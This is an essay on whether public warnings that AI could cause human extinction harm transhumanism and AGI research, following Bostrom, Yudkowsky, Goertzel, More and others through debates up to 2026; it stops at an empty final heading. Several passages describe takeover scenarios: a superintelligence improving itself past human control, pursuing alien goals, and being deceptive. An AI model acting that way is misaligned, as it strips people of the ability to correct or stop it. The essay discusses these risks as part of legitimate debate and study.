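# Does Warning of Extinction from AI Harm Transhumanism and the Strong-AI Movement?

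## The shared origins of transhumanism, the strong-AI movement and warnings about AI

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of the human body and mind. Many of its supporters also hope for machines more intelligent than any human. Several of the people who first warned that such machines could wipe out humanity were transhumanists, and some had set out to build them. Since at least 2010, others in the same circles, and later AI researchers and industry groups, have objected that these warnings do harm by frightening the public, funders and lawmakers. Most of the early figures on both sides knew one another.

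### Strong AI, superintelligence and the Singularity

The strong-AI movement consists of the researchers and supporters who aim to build AI with general ability at or above the human level. Most of them now call this goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses the term loosely, as is common, for AI that equals or beats people at a range of tasks.

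"Strong" here describes what a machine can do. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle gave "strong AI" another meaning, the claim that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind. The dispute over extinction does not depend on whether Searle's claim is true, because a machine that understood nothing in his sense might still plan better than any general and design better than any engineer.

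Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), credits the statistician I. J. Good with the first clear account, in 1965, of how it might come about. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention humanity would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

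In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". Vinge called this the Singularity, a word borrowed from mathematics and physics. Fisher and Severini, following a survey by the transhumanist Anders Sandberg, mention at least nine overlapping theories of it. People who later disagreed about AI risk mostly used the word to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and whatever came after that. Transhumanists never agreed on whether to expect it. Some thought a sudden break was likely, and others expected AI to change the world more gradually.

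### The Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. "Extropy" was a metaphorical opposite of entropy. According to Bostrom, More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. The principles of More's own version included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", which had a libertarian flavour and which he later replaced with "open society". Even so, a group that began with such principles was always going to be hard to persuade that governments should hold a technology back.

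The institute ran conferences, but its email list probably mattered more. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list in the mid-1990s. The regulars included Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson and the programmer Hal Finney, and they argued about the Singularity in some detail. In an exchange from September 1998, preserved in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Finney imagined new ideas leaving the laboratories faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead while others hung back, and he noted that such strain often ends in catastrophe.

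Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998. They wanted it to welcome transhumanists of all political views and to make the movement more academically respectable, without the "cultishness" that critics had seen in its earlier gatherings. Transhumanists were therefore concerned about their movement's reputation before the dispute over AI warnings began. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. It later changed its name to Humanity+.

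### Catastrophe in the movement's own documents

The WTA also had a journal, which Bostrom and Pearce started in 1998 as *The Journal of Transhumanism*, according to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*. It later became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and under that name it published the paper that most later discussion of human extinction takes its vocabulary from.

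*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome could "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition reflects transhumanist ideas. One of Bostrom's four classes of disaster, the "crunch", covers cases in which human life goes on but humanity never develops into posthumans, beings with capacities far beyond those of people today. A permanent halt to technology would therefore count as an existential disaster even if nobody died. Anyone who accepts the definition has reason to fear both unsafe superintelligence and never building superintelligence.

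Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct roughly by probability, but warned readers not to rely on the order. He placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might unknowingly be living, and just ahead of engineered viruses. In his example, a superintelligence does harm without malice because its makers mistakenly gave it a subordinate goal as its highest one. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

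In a 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster from all causes combined below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion. He recommended raising public awareness of existential risks so that political debate about countermeasures could begin. In the same paper, he also argued for developing superintelligence early, reasoning that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that it could help against the other risks he listed.

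*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), the movement's founding statement, also addresses the risk of disaster. Twenty-two people, including More, Morrow, Sandberg, Pearce, Bostrom and the artist Natasha Vita-More, drew up the first version in 1998. The board of Humanity+ adopted the present wording in March 2009, after several rounds of changes. The declaration begins with the hope of overcoming ageing, involuntary suffering and humanity's confinement to Earth. The third of its eight points concerns "serious risks, especially from the misuse of new technologies", and the possible loss of most or even all of what people value. The fourth calls for research into these prospects and for forums in which people can discuss what to do. Under the fifth, reducing existential risks and preserving life and health should both be "heavily funded".

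None of the points about danger mentions AI. They emphasize misuse, which suggests people doing harm with a technology more than a technology doing harm by itself. Artificial minds come up only in the seventh point, as beings whose well-being transhumanists should care about.

Wording from 2009 is weak evidence of what transhumanists believed in 1998, but other early texts support the same conclusion. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom described possible futures ranging from "unlimited bliss to the extinction of intelligent life". The 2003 edition of the movement's FAQ, which Bostrom wrote and the WTA published, had entries on whether future technologies could cause human extinction and whether to ban them. In the essay *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom wrote that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism". These are largely the views of one influential man. In his own history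 of the movement, Bostrom wrote only that reducing existential risk had been a central preoccupation for "some transhumanists", naming himself, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who never attended college, was enthusiastic about AI before he became concerned about its risk. In April 1999, still a teenager, he founded an email list for "Singularitarians", who were to pool their time, brains, influence and money. His announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), describes the Extropians list as the new list's parent. On 1 January 2000 he told the Extropians about *The Plan to Singularity*. Under the plan, open-source development would start an AI industry, and a self-improving "seed AI" would then raise its own intelligence until it could decide what to do next. His target date was 2010.

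That July he and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and now describes its founding goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". Yudkowsky stated the long-term purpose more bluntly in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an early notice inviting donations, as "to directly implement" the Singularity.

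These plans included safety. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the institute's tax forms gave its mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, where "Friendly" meant having benevolent goals. But by his later account, Yudkowsky at first treated friendliness as an extra precaution. He had grown up assuming that any step towards superintelligence was good.

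In a series of blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky described how that assumption gave way. The turning point in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) is the idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Human intelligence and natural selection are two examples. A device in a science-fiction story he was trying to write gave him a third, and he could then see what they had in common. An optimisation process need not favour good outcomes. An intelligent machine needs a model of which actions lead to which results and a way of scoring those results. It will steer towards the highest score under whatever scoring its makers put in.

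Yudkowsky then reexamined an AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. To the extent that the design was coherent enough to do anything, it would have converted everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated this change of mind to late 2002 and wrote that it finally broke his "childhood technophilia". He concluded that he should stop preparing to write code and admit that he did not yet know how to build such an AI safely. The date is uncertain, because he was writing about six years later and admitted that he was no longer sure of the order of events or even the year. In MIRI's own chronology, the change took place between 2000 and 2003.

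He still meant to help build superintelligence once he understood how to make it safe, and others who hoped to build it were still reading him. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, replied under the 2008 post that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on safety first was unlikely to win the race. Ben Goertzel, another AGI researcher, commented that thinking the problem through before building anything was ordinary theoretical AI research.

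Yudkowsky's public position hardened over time. He told Horgan in a later interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that outcomes are "not good by default" but that hard work could make them good. By then he had also stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings. MIRI now calls for a halt to all AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to give AI goals compatible with human values. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky and his old acquaintances More, Sandberg and Vita-More met online to debate AI again in January 2026.

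### One community, two views

Yudkowsky's turn did not immediately split the community. He helped edit version 2.0 of the World Transhumanist Association's list of frequently asked questions, and the association thanked him by name. From 2006 to 2012, SIAI held the yearly Singularity Summit conference, which covered brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine as well as AI. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres later treated these overlapping groups as part of a single ideology, under the acronym TESCREAL.

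Goertzel's career shows how close the overlap was. In 2008 SIAI and Goertzel's company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI. SIAI was the institute most worried about unsafe AI, and it funded this project some five years after its founder's change of heart. While the funding lasted, Goertzel held the title of SIAI's Director of Research, although he directed only OpenCog there. He gave up the title some time after SIAI decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its aims, but stayed on as an adviser. He spoke at the Singularity Summits and praised SIAI for inviting speakers who disagreed with it. By 2010 he chaired Humanity+, whose board included Michael Vassar, then the head of SIAI.

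Goertzel described all this in an October 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank close to the movement. The essay was about what he called SIAI's "Scary Idea". In it he wrote that he would like to become "a transhuman superbeing", and he accepted that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity.

The dispute began among people who wanted much the same future and agreed that superintelligence might destroy it. They disagreed about how likely that was, and about whether warning the public would protect that future or scare people out of building it.

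## What it means to say that warnings harm a movement

An extinction warning is a public statement that advanced AI could or will wipe out humanity. Anyone who wants to show that such warnings do more harm than good needs four premises:

1. Extinction warnings reach the public, funders and lawmakers, who believe them.
2. That belief lowers their support for AI research or for transhumanism.
3. The lost support delays or forfeits large benefits.
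4. The warnings do not reduce the danger enough to make up for the loss.

The first two premises, if true, show that a movement loses support. The third adds that this harms everyone who would have benefited, and the fourth that the warnings do more harm than good. All four could be true even if the warnings are correct. A critic could accept the fourth because they think the danger is tiny, or because they think it is large but public talk does nothing to reduce it.

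### Evidence for and against each premise

People can hear a warning without believing it. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, objected to the claim that anyone who built advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He wrote that the idea would be harmful "if more people believed it", and that he was glad so few did. By his account, most of the harm had yet to happen. The audience is far larger now. Lennard (2026) reported in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all urged a slowdown in AI development in September 2026 because of the danger to humanity. Surveys can show how many members of the public believe them, but budgets and votes are better evidence of whether funders and lawmakers do.

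An experiment is the cleanest way to test whether believing an extinction warning lowers support for AI research. Researchers can show a warning to a random half of a group, show the other half something neutral, and ask everyone whether AI research deserves public money. Real events involve higher stakes but are harder to interpret. The Nasdaq share index fell 1% on 14 September 2026, after the executives' warnings, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Reuters' *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026) describes a sharp fall in early Asian trading. But the executives had also called for a slowdown, so even investors who thought the threat was nonsense had a reason to sell shares in companies that might soon grow more slowly. One day's share prices are also weak evidence about research budgets.

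Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and so has a financial interest in AI investment, says that doomsday talk discourages investment. Çelebi (2026) writes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams “doomsday” AI narratives* that he meant investment in AI safety in particular. If Huang is right, the warnings add to the danger, which would support the fourth premise as well as the second.

To show that lost support delays benefits, a critic has to find work that stopped and that nobody else took up. The possible loss is enormous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes in a world without superintelligence. Critics of delay use such figures to argue that lives and benefits are lost for each year that a beneficial technology arrives later. Goertzel wrote that to avoid creating beneficial AGI out of speculative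 fear was "killing my grandma". Yet in the same essay he called AGI near-inevitable and wrote that humanity was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. If so, warnings cannot delay AGI by much. A defender of his position could reply that warnings might still slow the careful projects while reckless ones carried on.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a warning prevented. Researchers can only look for steps along the way, such as a safety programme that began because of a warning or a law that made a company change its plans. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* grants the case for danger for the sake of argument and still concludes that the warners' political strategy cannot work. ("Doomer" is a usually hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause extinction.)

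How long it is worth delaying superintelligence depends on the size of the danger and on how fast safety research reduces it. In Bostrom's model, a low initial risk usually favours launching at once, while a higher one justifies waiting, typically for less than ten years. Very slow progress on safety mostly favours an earlier launch, since waiting then reduces the risk only slightly. The model counts only the interests of people already alive, and counting future generations as well could justify much longer delays.

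About 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 62 million a year, which is three-quarters of one per cent of everyone now alive. Suppose that a warning delays superintelligence by a year and, to be generous to the critic, that superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths. Counting only people now alive, the warning would still be expected to save more lives than the delay lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Nobody can measure a change that small in a risk that experts estimate so differently.

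### Three objections that people run together

Critics of extinction warnings often make more than one complaint at once. In a 2024 interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made two claims, either of which could be true without the other. She called the claim that AI could destroy humanity very unlikely, and said that concentrating on it takes the focus away from things that matter now.

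The false-alarm objection is that the warnings do harm because they are mistaken or exaggerated. The keep-it-quiet objection is that people should not discuss AI risk in public, whether or not the risk is real, because discussion threatens the field's funding, freedom or reputation. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists this objection separately from the complaint that present-day problems should come first. That complaint is close to the distraction objection, which is that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from harms AI is already causing.

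If everyone learned that the danger was as great as the gloomiest warnings claim, Ball would have to withdraw his objection, because *We're all going to die, but not from AI* treats extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. A laboratory director who wanted to keep the danger quiet could still object, arguing that frightened lawmakers write bad rules and that a well-funded field has the best chance of fixing the problem in private.

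The discovery would not answer the distraction objection either. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* contrasts the theoretical danger with the actual situation of an Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates, and that worker would be no better off. Lennard makes the same objection "regardless" of what the executives believe. People can also worry about both present harm and the theoretical danger. *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a statement from Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance and warfare, demands regulation that deals with the harm already done and prevents future harm.

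The truth of a warning affects how strong these objections are, because hiding a likely catastrophe is harder to defend than hiding an unlikely one. But proving that the danger is real would not be enough to answer someone who thinks that talking about it backfires.

Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction objection down into four supposed effects of extinction talk: it increases hype and investment, helps tech executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and turns politicians towards AI that does not yet exist. For each effect, they asked whether it was real, whether extinction talk caused it and whether it would distract anyone. They judged the objection largely unsupported, though they allowed for some trade-offs. They found no evidence that extinction talk had caused the rise in investment, and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for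 both the investment and the worry. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Experiments can directly test whether extinction messages make people care less about present harms.

The claim about investment is also hard to reconcile with the four-premise argument, in which warnings drive support away. Both could be true of different funders or at different times, but a critic can't consistently make both claims about the same money.

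### "Alarmist" and "alarming"

A warning is alarming if it frightens the people who hear it, and alarmist if it overstates the danger. A correct diagnosis of cancer is alarming without being alarmist, and a false prophecy of disaster is alarmist even if everybody ignores it.

The accuracy of most of the warnings is difficult to judge because they state probabilities. If someone gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction and humanity survives, that does not refute the estimate. A critic has to show that the evidence available at the time supported a much lower number. Goertzel considered "AI could kill everyone" accurate but thought "AI will probably kill everyone" went well beyond the evidence.

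Whether a warning is sincere is a separate question from whether it is helpful or correct, and a well-meant warning that is unhelpful can still be correct. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thinks that the insiders who warn of doom believe what they are saying, but that their sincerity gives nobody else a reason to believe it. According to Ma (2026), Huang also grants that people who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to be helpful, though TechSpot quotes him calling the "doomer narrative" "not helpful to society".

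### What a movement can lose

Money is the most obvious thing a movement can lose, but it can also lose recruits. Goertzel pointed out that anyone who fully accepted SIAI's idea should neither work on practical AGI projects nor publish theory about how to build AGI. SIAI's researchers were doing no practical AGI work for that reason, though they stayed in the field by working on safety.

An industry can lose legal freedom to new restrictions even as investors give it more money. Yampolskiy suggests that developers fear a moratorium like the one on human cloning. Public standing probably matters most to a small movement whose aims sound strange.

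Warnings can also divide a movement. After Goertzel described his AGI project on his blog, commenters told him they hoped it would fail so that he would not kill everybody. One compared going ahead without complete certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. More recent disputes are also harsh. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, found things to admire in both Bostrom and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but called the case for speeding up AI in their recent papers "abhorrent". It is hard to tell whether warnings cause such splits or only expose existing disagreements.

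Warnings can also endanger people. Someone who believes that a researcher is about to kill everyone may decide to attack the researcher. Unlike the other harms, this requires only one believer, so a survey in which most people disregard the warnings would not show that researchers are safe.

### Why transhumanism and AI research can fare differently

The strong-AI movement and transhumanism depend on different people, though Goertzel, who chaired Humanity+ while he was building an AGI, would have seen harm to either as harm to both. AI companies depend on investors and customers, most of whom have no interest in transhumanism. Transhumanism has less money to lose and relies more on its reputation. It also needs legal freedom for things like life extension and genetic enhancement, which people can pursue without AGI.

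AI companies could prosper while the public came to see transhumanists as happy to let machines replace humanity. Conversely, a government might freeze work on AGI and spend the money on the biology of ageing, which would severely harm AGI laboratories but greatly benefit many transhumanists.

Harming a movement is also different from harming its aims. Suppose a warning closed every AGI laboratory for ten years and so prevented extinction. It would have harmed AI research, and perhaps embarrassed Humanity+, but saved everything transhumanists hope for. If the warning instead led to a permanent ban on advanced technology, it could end those hopes even if everyone survived.

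### Three invented cases

A true warning can cost a field its funding. Suppose a researcher correctly shows that the standard way of training AI will eventually produce systems that nobody can control. Funders withdraw, laboratories close and graduates go into other work. The warning has harmed the field, and colleagues who urged the researcher to keep quiet were right that it would. Whether it did harm on balance depends on what happens elsewhere. If the closures prevent anyone from building such a system, that benefit far outweighs the lost funding. But if a rival country carries on with the same method, the field has lost its money and the world may be no safer.

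A false warning can raise a field's funding. A company might announce that its next model could exterminate humanity when the model could do no such thing. Investors might then reason that anything so dangerous must be powerful, and put in more money. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks actual warnings work partly this way, although he allows that the risk may also be real. AlgorithmWatch likewise complains that outlooks centred on AGI and the far future receive outsized resources.

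Here the warning is false, yet the second premise fails, at least with respect to money. The field might still be harmed later, when investors find out what they have bought. The company's motives are a separate question. In the real dispute, Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic existed. He cannot have started doing so to sell its products, though the warnings may help sell them now.

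Suppose the leading laboratories privately agree that the risk is real and that they will say nothing about it. Funding continues for eight years, until an employee leaks the minutes. The field then has to answer for both the danger and hiding it, and lawmakers who would earlier have accepted safety tests vote for a ban instead. Yampolskiy draws a comparison with the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. The leak would do damage even if the risk later proved to be small, because people would resent the concealment.

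The fair comparison is therefore between the harm of warning and the harm of staying silent, including the chance that someone reveals what was kept quiet. Silence might still do less harm if exposure were unlikely, but secrets are hard to keep in an industry with thousands of employees. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop its staff from alerting regulators to safety risks.

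## The transhumanist case against extinction warnings, and the replies

### Bill Joy and the Extropians

Ten years before Goertzel's essay, transhumanists argued in public over a warning from someone outside their circle. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, said his unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, published in *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work, a step he called "relinquishment".

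Max More answered Bill Joy within weeks. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he accused Joy of ignoring what others had already written about these technologies. His press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), called relinquishment unethical and denied that it would help humanity survive. Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. Transhumanists have continued to use both arguments, though they conflict a little, since there is not much point in calling it unethical to try to stop a technology that nobody can stop.

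*Wired* printed responses from 85 readers, and in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) a member of the Extropians' mailing list reported with disappointment that most of them favoured Joy. Letter-writers are a poor sample of the public, but *Wired* was usually upbeat about technology. Yudkowsky, who was then still trying to bring about superintelligence, told the list in *Re: Bill Joy again* (2001) that the threats Joy described were more or less real and that only Joy's remedies were unworkable. He has since adopted a remedy much like Joy's for AI.

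### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Hostile comments on Goertzel's blog prompted his October 2010 essay on the IEET website. He said there were many, and that other people had written to him privately. He defined the "Scary Idea" as the claim that building AGI without something like a proof of safety is highly likely to bring about an "involuntary" end to the human race. The word "involuntary" matters because he wanted everyone to be free either to become something more than human or to stay as they were.

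Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for the idea, so he put one together from four beliefs common around SIAI. In outline, if somebody builds an advanced AGI without proof that it will be friendly, it will probably undergo a "hard takeoff", improving itself so quickly that people have little hope of stopping it. Only a tiny fraction of all possible minds would care about people, so the resulting superintelligence probably won't. Giving it roughly human values would not help, because human values are fragile and a rough copy would soon turn into something with little respect for them. Goertzel agreed that the argument made sense if one accepted the premises.

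For the most part he didn't. He found it plausible that a mind picked at random would be unfriendly, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He doubted that human values are fragile, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until a machine had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong sense of what would happen if a hard takeoff began from an AGI that seemed friendly but hadn't been proven so. He thought researchers would have to learn that by experimenting with early systems.

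Much of this amounts to saying that nobody knows. Goertzel could fairly say that SIAI had not shown doom to be likely, but he had not shown it to be unlikely, and even an unlikely danger can justify a lot of caution.

He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof SIAI wanted, because any proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which physicists sometimes revise, and because "friendliness" is too vague to state as a mathematical goal. He suspected, too, that a general intelligence running on realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. His own GOLEM design, which he thought might lead to a provably safe AGI, needed far too much computing power to be practical. If he was right, asking for proof before anyone builds AGI amounts to asking for a permanent ban.

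Goertzel's alternative was to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and develop a theory of AGI ethics by studying how they behaved. Humanity would then decide whether to go ahead with superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technologies. So he accepted that a pause might one day be right, but objected to halting before there was anything to study. Believers in the Scary Idea objected even to these early experiments, because they thought one of the toddlers might rapidly become superhuman.

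So he was making a false-alarm objection when he called the idea potentially harmful. He credited SIAI with usefully bringing such ideas to futurists' attention, and he did not ask it to keep quiet.

On LessWrong, a forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, much of the discussion of *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* was about whether intelligence brings empathy. One commenter argued that a superintelligence that wiped people out would give up endless opportunities to cooperate. Another cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with the less able. The reply was that the principle fails if the stronger party can take the weaker one apart and build a better trading partner from the pieces.

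Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran SIAI, had a similar argument with Goertzel in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts with Muehlhauser's list of what they seemed to agree on: involuntary death is bad and technology can prevent it, AGI is likely this century, and AGI could be an existential risk or the best thing that ever happens to humanity. They soon disagreed about goals. Goertzel felt that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal, somehow out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standards of Goertzel's own goals, and that a machine with different goals could pursue it intelligently.

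Muehlhauser seems right about that, but his point shows only that great intelligence and terrible goals can go together, not how often they will in the machines people build.

### From exaggeration to self-fulfilling prophecy

In 2010 Goertzel had been glad that few people believed the Scary Idea. Five years later Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had warned of the danger, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had won wide praise. Goertzel's *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015) describes how reactions to his work had changed. People used to tell him he was nuts. Now they were as likely to ask, hadn't Google already done what he was trying to do, and then, wasn't Hawking worried that it would kill everybody?

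He called this "a minor epidemic of pessimism", but he also reported widespread optimism that AGI was achievable. If his impression was accurate, fear of AGI and belief that it was achievable were growing together, and a field can do well when that happens.

In 2015 he complained mainly about exaggeration. He thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky had reasonable arguments that the worst case would be dire, but often talked as if they had shown it to be likely. He also thought they mistook the dangers of one design, a machine that maximises a reward, for dangers of AI in general.

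Goertzel's account of Bostrom seems inconsistent with his own earlier essay. In 2010 he listed Bostrom, with Robin Hanson and Kurzweil, among the knowledgeable futurists who did not accept the Scary Idea. In 2015 he described Bostrom as believing that superintelligence would very likely lead to outcomes like the extermination of all humans unless its makers met extremely particular conditions. That belief is very nearly the Scary Idea, so either Bostrom had changed his mind or Goertzel had misjudged him in 2010.

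Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In his reply, *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited his AI company in New York in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop, or at least to think much harder about safety. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed Goertzel Flare, a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself.

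Goertzel wrote that his conclusions were largely the same as in 2010, but he now answered the point about random minds more sharply. He argued that nobody is going to pick a mind at random, because people will start their AGIs off with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

The harm he feared had also changed since 2010, when he worried about the people who would die for lack of AGI. Now he worried that "fear-mongering" would drive development underground, to the least scrupulous developers, or lead to regulation that gave control to a small elite. He called the book's message "profoundly counterproductive" and thought it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy by leaving the field to people who don't care about safety. The newer worry fits better with his belief that AGI is coming whatever anyone does.

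Goertzel describes how this could happen but gives no example of a warning that has driven AI work underground. He also has a stake, because his organisations SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance develop the kind of decentralised AI platform he recommends as safer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. As one reader pointed out under the article, they do not say that beneficial AGI is impossible.

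### Max More's "existential opportunity"

More's 2023 essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity* argues that people who fear advanced AI should also consider how much better it could make things. It draws on a calculation by the writer Rohit Krishnan, which lists eight conditions for an AI catastrophe. The AI must have real intelligence, behave as an agent, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and be deceptive. If all eight must hold, multiplying their probabilities usually gives a small number.

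How small the combined probability is depends on the probability assigned to each condition. Eight conditions at 50% each give 0.4%, while eight at 90% each give 43%. The conditions also aren't independent: an AI that improves itself and deceives people is more likely to be uncontrollable, so multiplying eight separate estimates will probably understate the danger.

David Wood (2023) raised another objection in *The rise of AI*. Wood, a futurist who shares More's hopes for AI, pointed out that it could cause a catastrophe in many ways, through design flaws, hacking or unforeseen interactions with other AIs. He argued that estimating the total risk therefore means adding up the probabilities of the different routes. In a comment under the post, More partly agreed. He had been uneasy about multiplying the probabilities and had ended up presenting his own list simply as obstacles to disaster.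 He still thought that approach mostly suited the specific scenario of AI doom, but accepted that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks.

Wood also accused More of offering only two choices, stopping out of fear or rushing ahead for the benefits. He imagined travellers who see a lush valley across a river that may have alligators in it. They could turn back or plunge in, but they could also look for a better place to cross and build a bridge.

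More denied that he had ruled this out. His essay proposed holding AI's makers and users liable for harm, along with insurance and other measures that would slow development compared with doing nothing. He opposed a central AI regulator because he thought such agencies almost always become harmful, and he cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the classic example.

Wood and More still disagreed, mainly about regulators. Wood accepted trial and error where a failure would be local, but not where it could ruin everyone. More's preference for liability is weakest in the second case, because no one would survive an extinction to bring a claim.

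### The debate of January 2026

More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky debated the issue again at an online Humanity+ event on 9 January 2026. According to Mindplex, whose reporter openly sides with the transhumanists, More emphasized the risks of not using AGI. He said that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AGI could help.

Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unofficial summary of the recording, gives more of the exchange. More argued that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could prevent AI development, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. He also asked why many AIs with different training and under different pressures would all turn on people. Yudkowsky replied, in part, that a machine with a thousand goals is no friendlier than a machine with one if none of those goals includes people's welfare.

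Sandberg took a position between the two. He favoured "Swiss cheese" safety, in which every layer of protection has holes but several layers together stop most failures. He conceded that this protection would eventually fail, and said the practical question was whether people could build enough layers. Vita-More wanted people to give machines' preferences some consideration, and saw more promise in merging with AI than in fearing it.

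When asked what to do about countries that broke an agreement not to build AI, Yudkowsky said that the United States and China should be ready to bomb those countries' data centres with conventional weapons. His answer gives some support to More's fear of coercion, though a treaty enforced by two rival powers is far from a world government.

Yudkowsky has not given up on transhumanism altogether. He said he had some hope for making humans more intelligent, because many people start out friendly and we can tell whether an attempt to make them smarter has worked. He was also fairly receptive to Sandberg's idea of copying human brains into software. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest genetically engineering a team of geniuses to help humanity through the transition. They probably wouldn't suggest this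 if they wanted to discredit transhumanism.

Yudkowsky said the four had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That is mostly fair, since none of them wants AI to kill everyone. But they could still differ over how much coercion, or how many deaths from ageing, they would accept to lower the risk.

### What a year of delay costs

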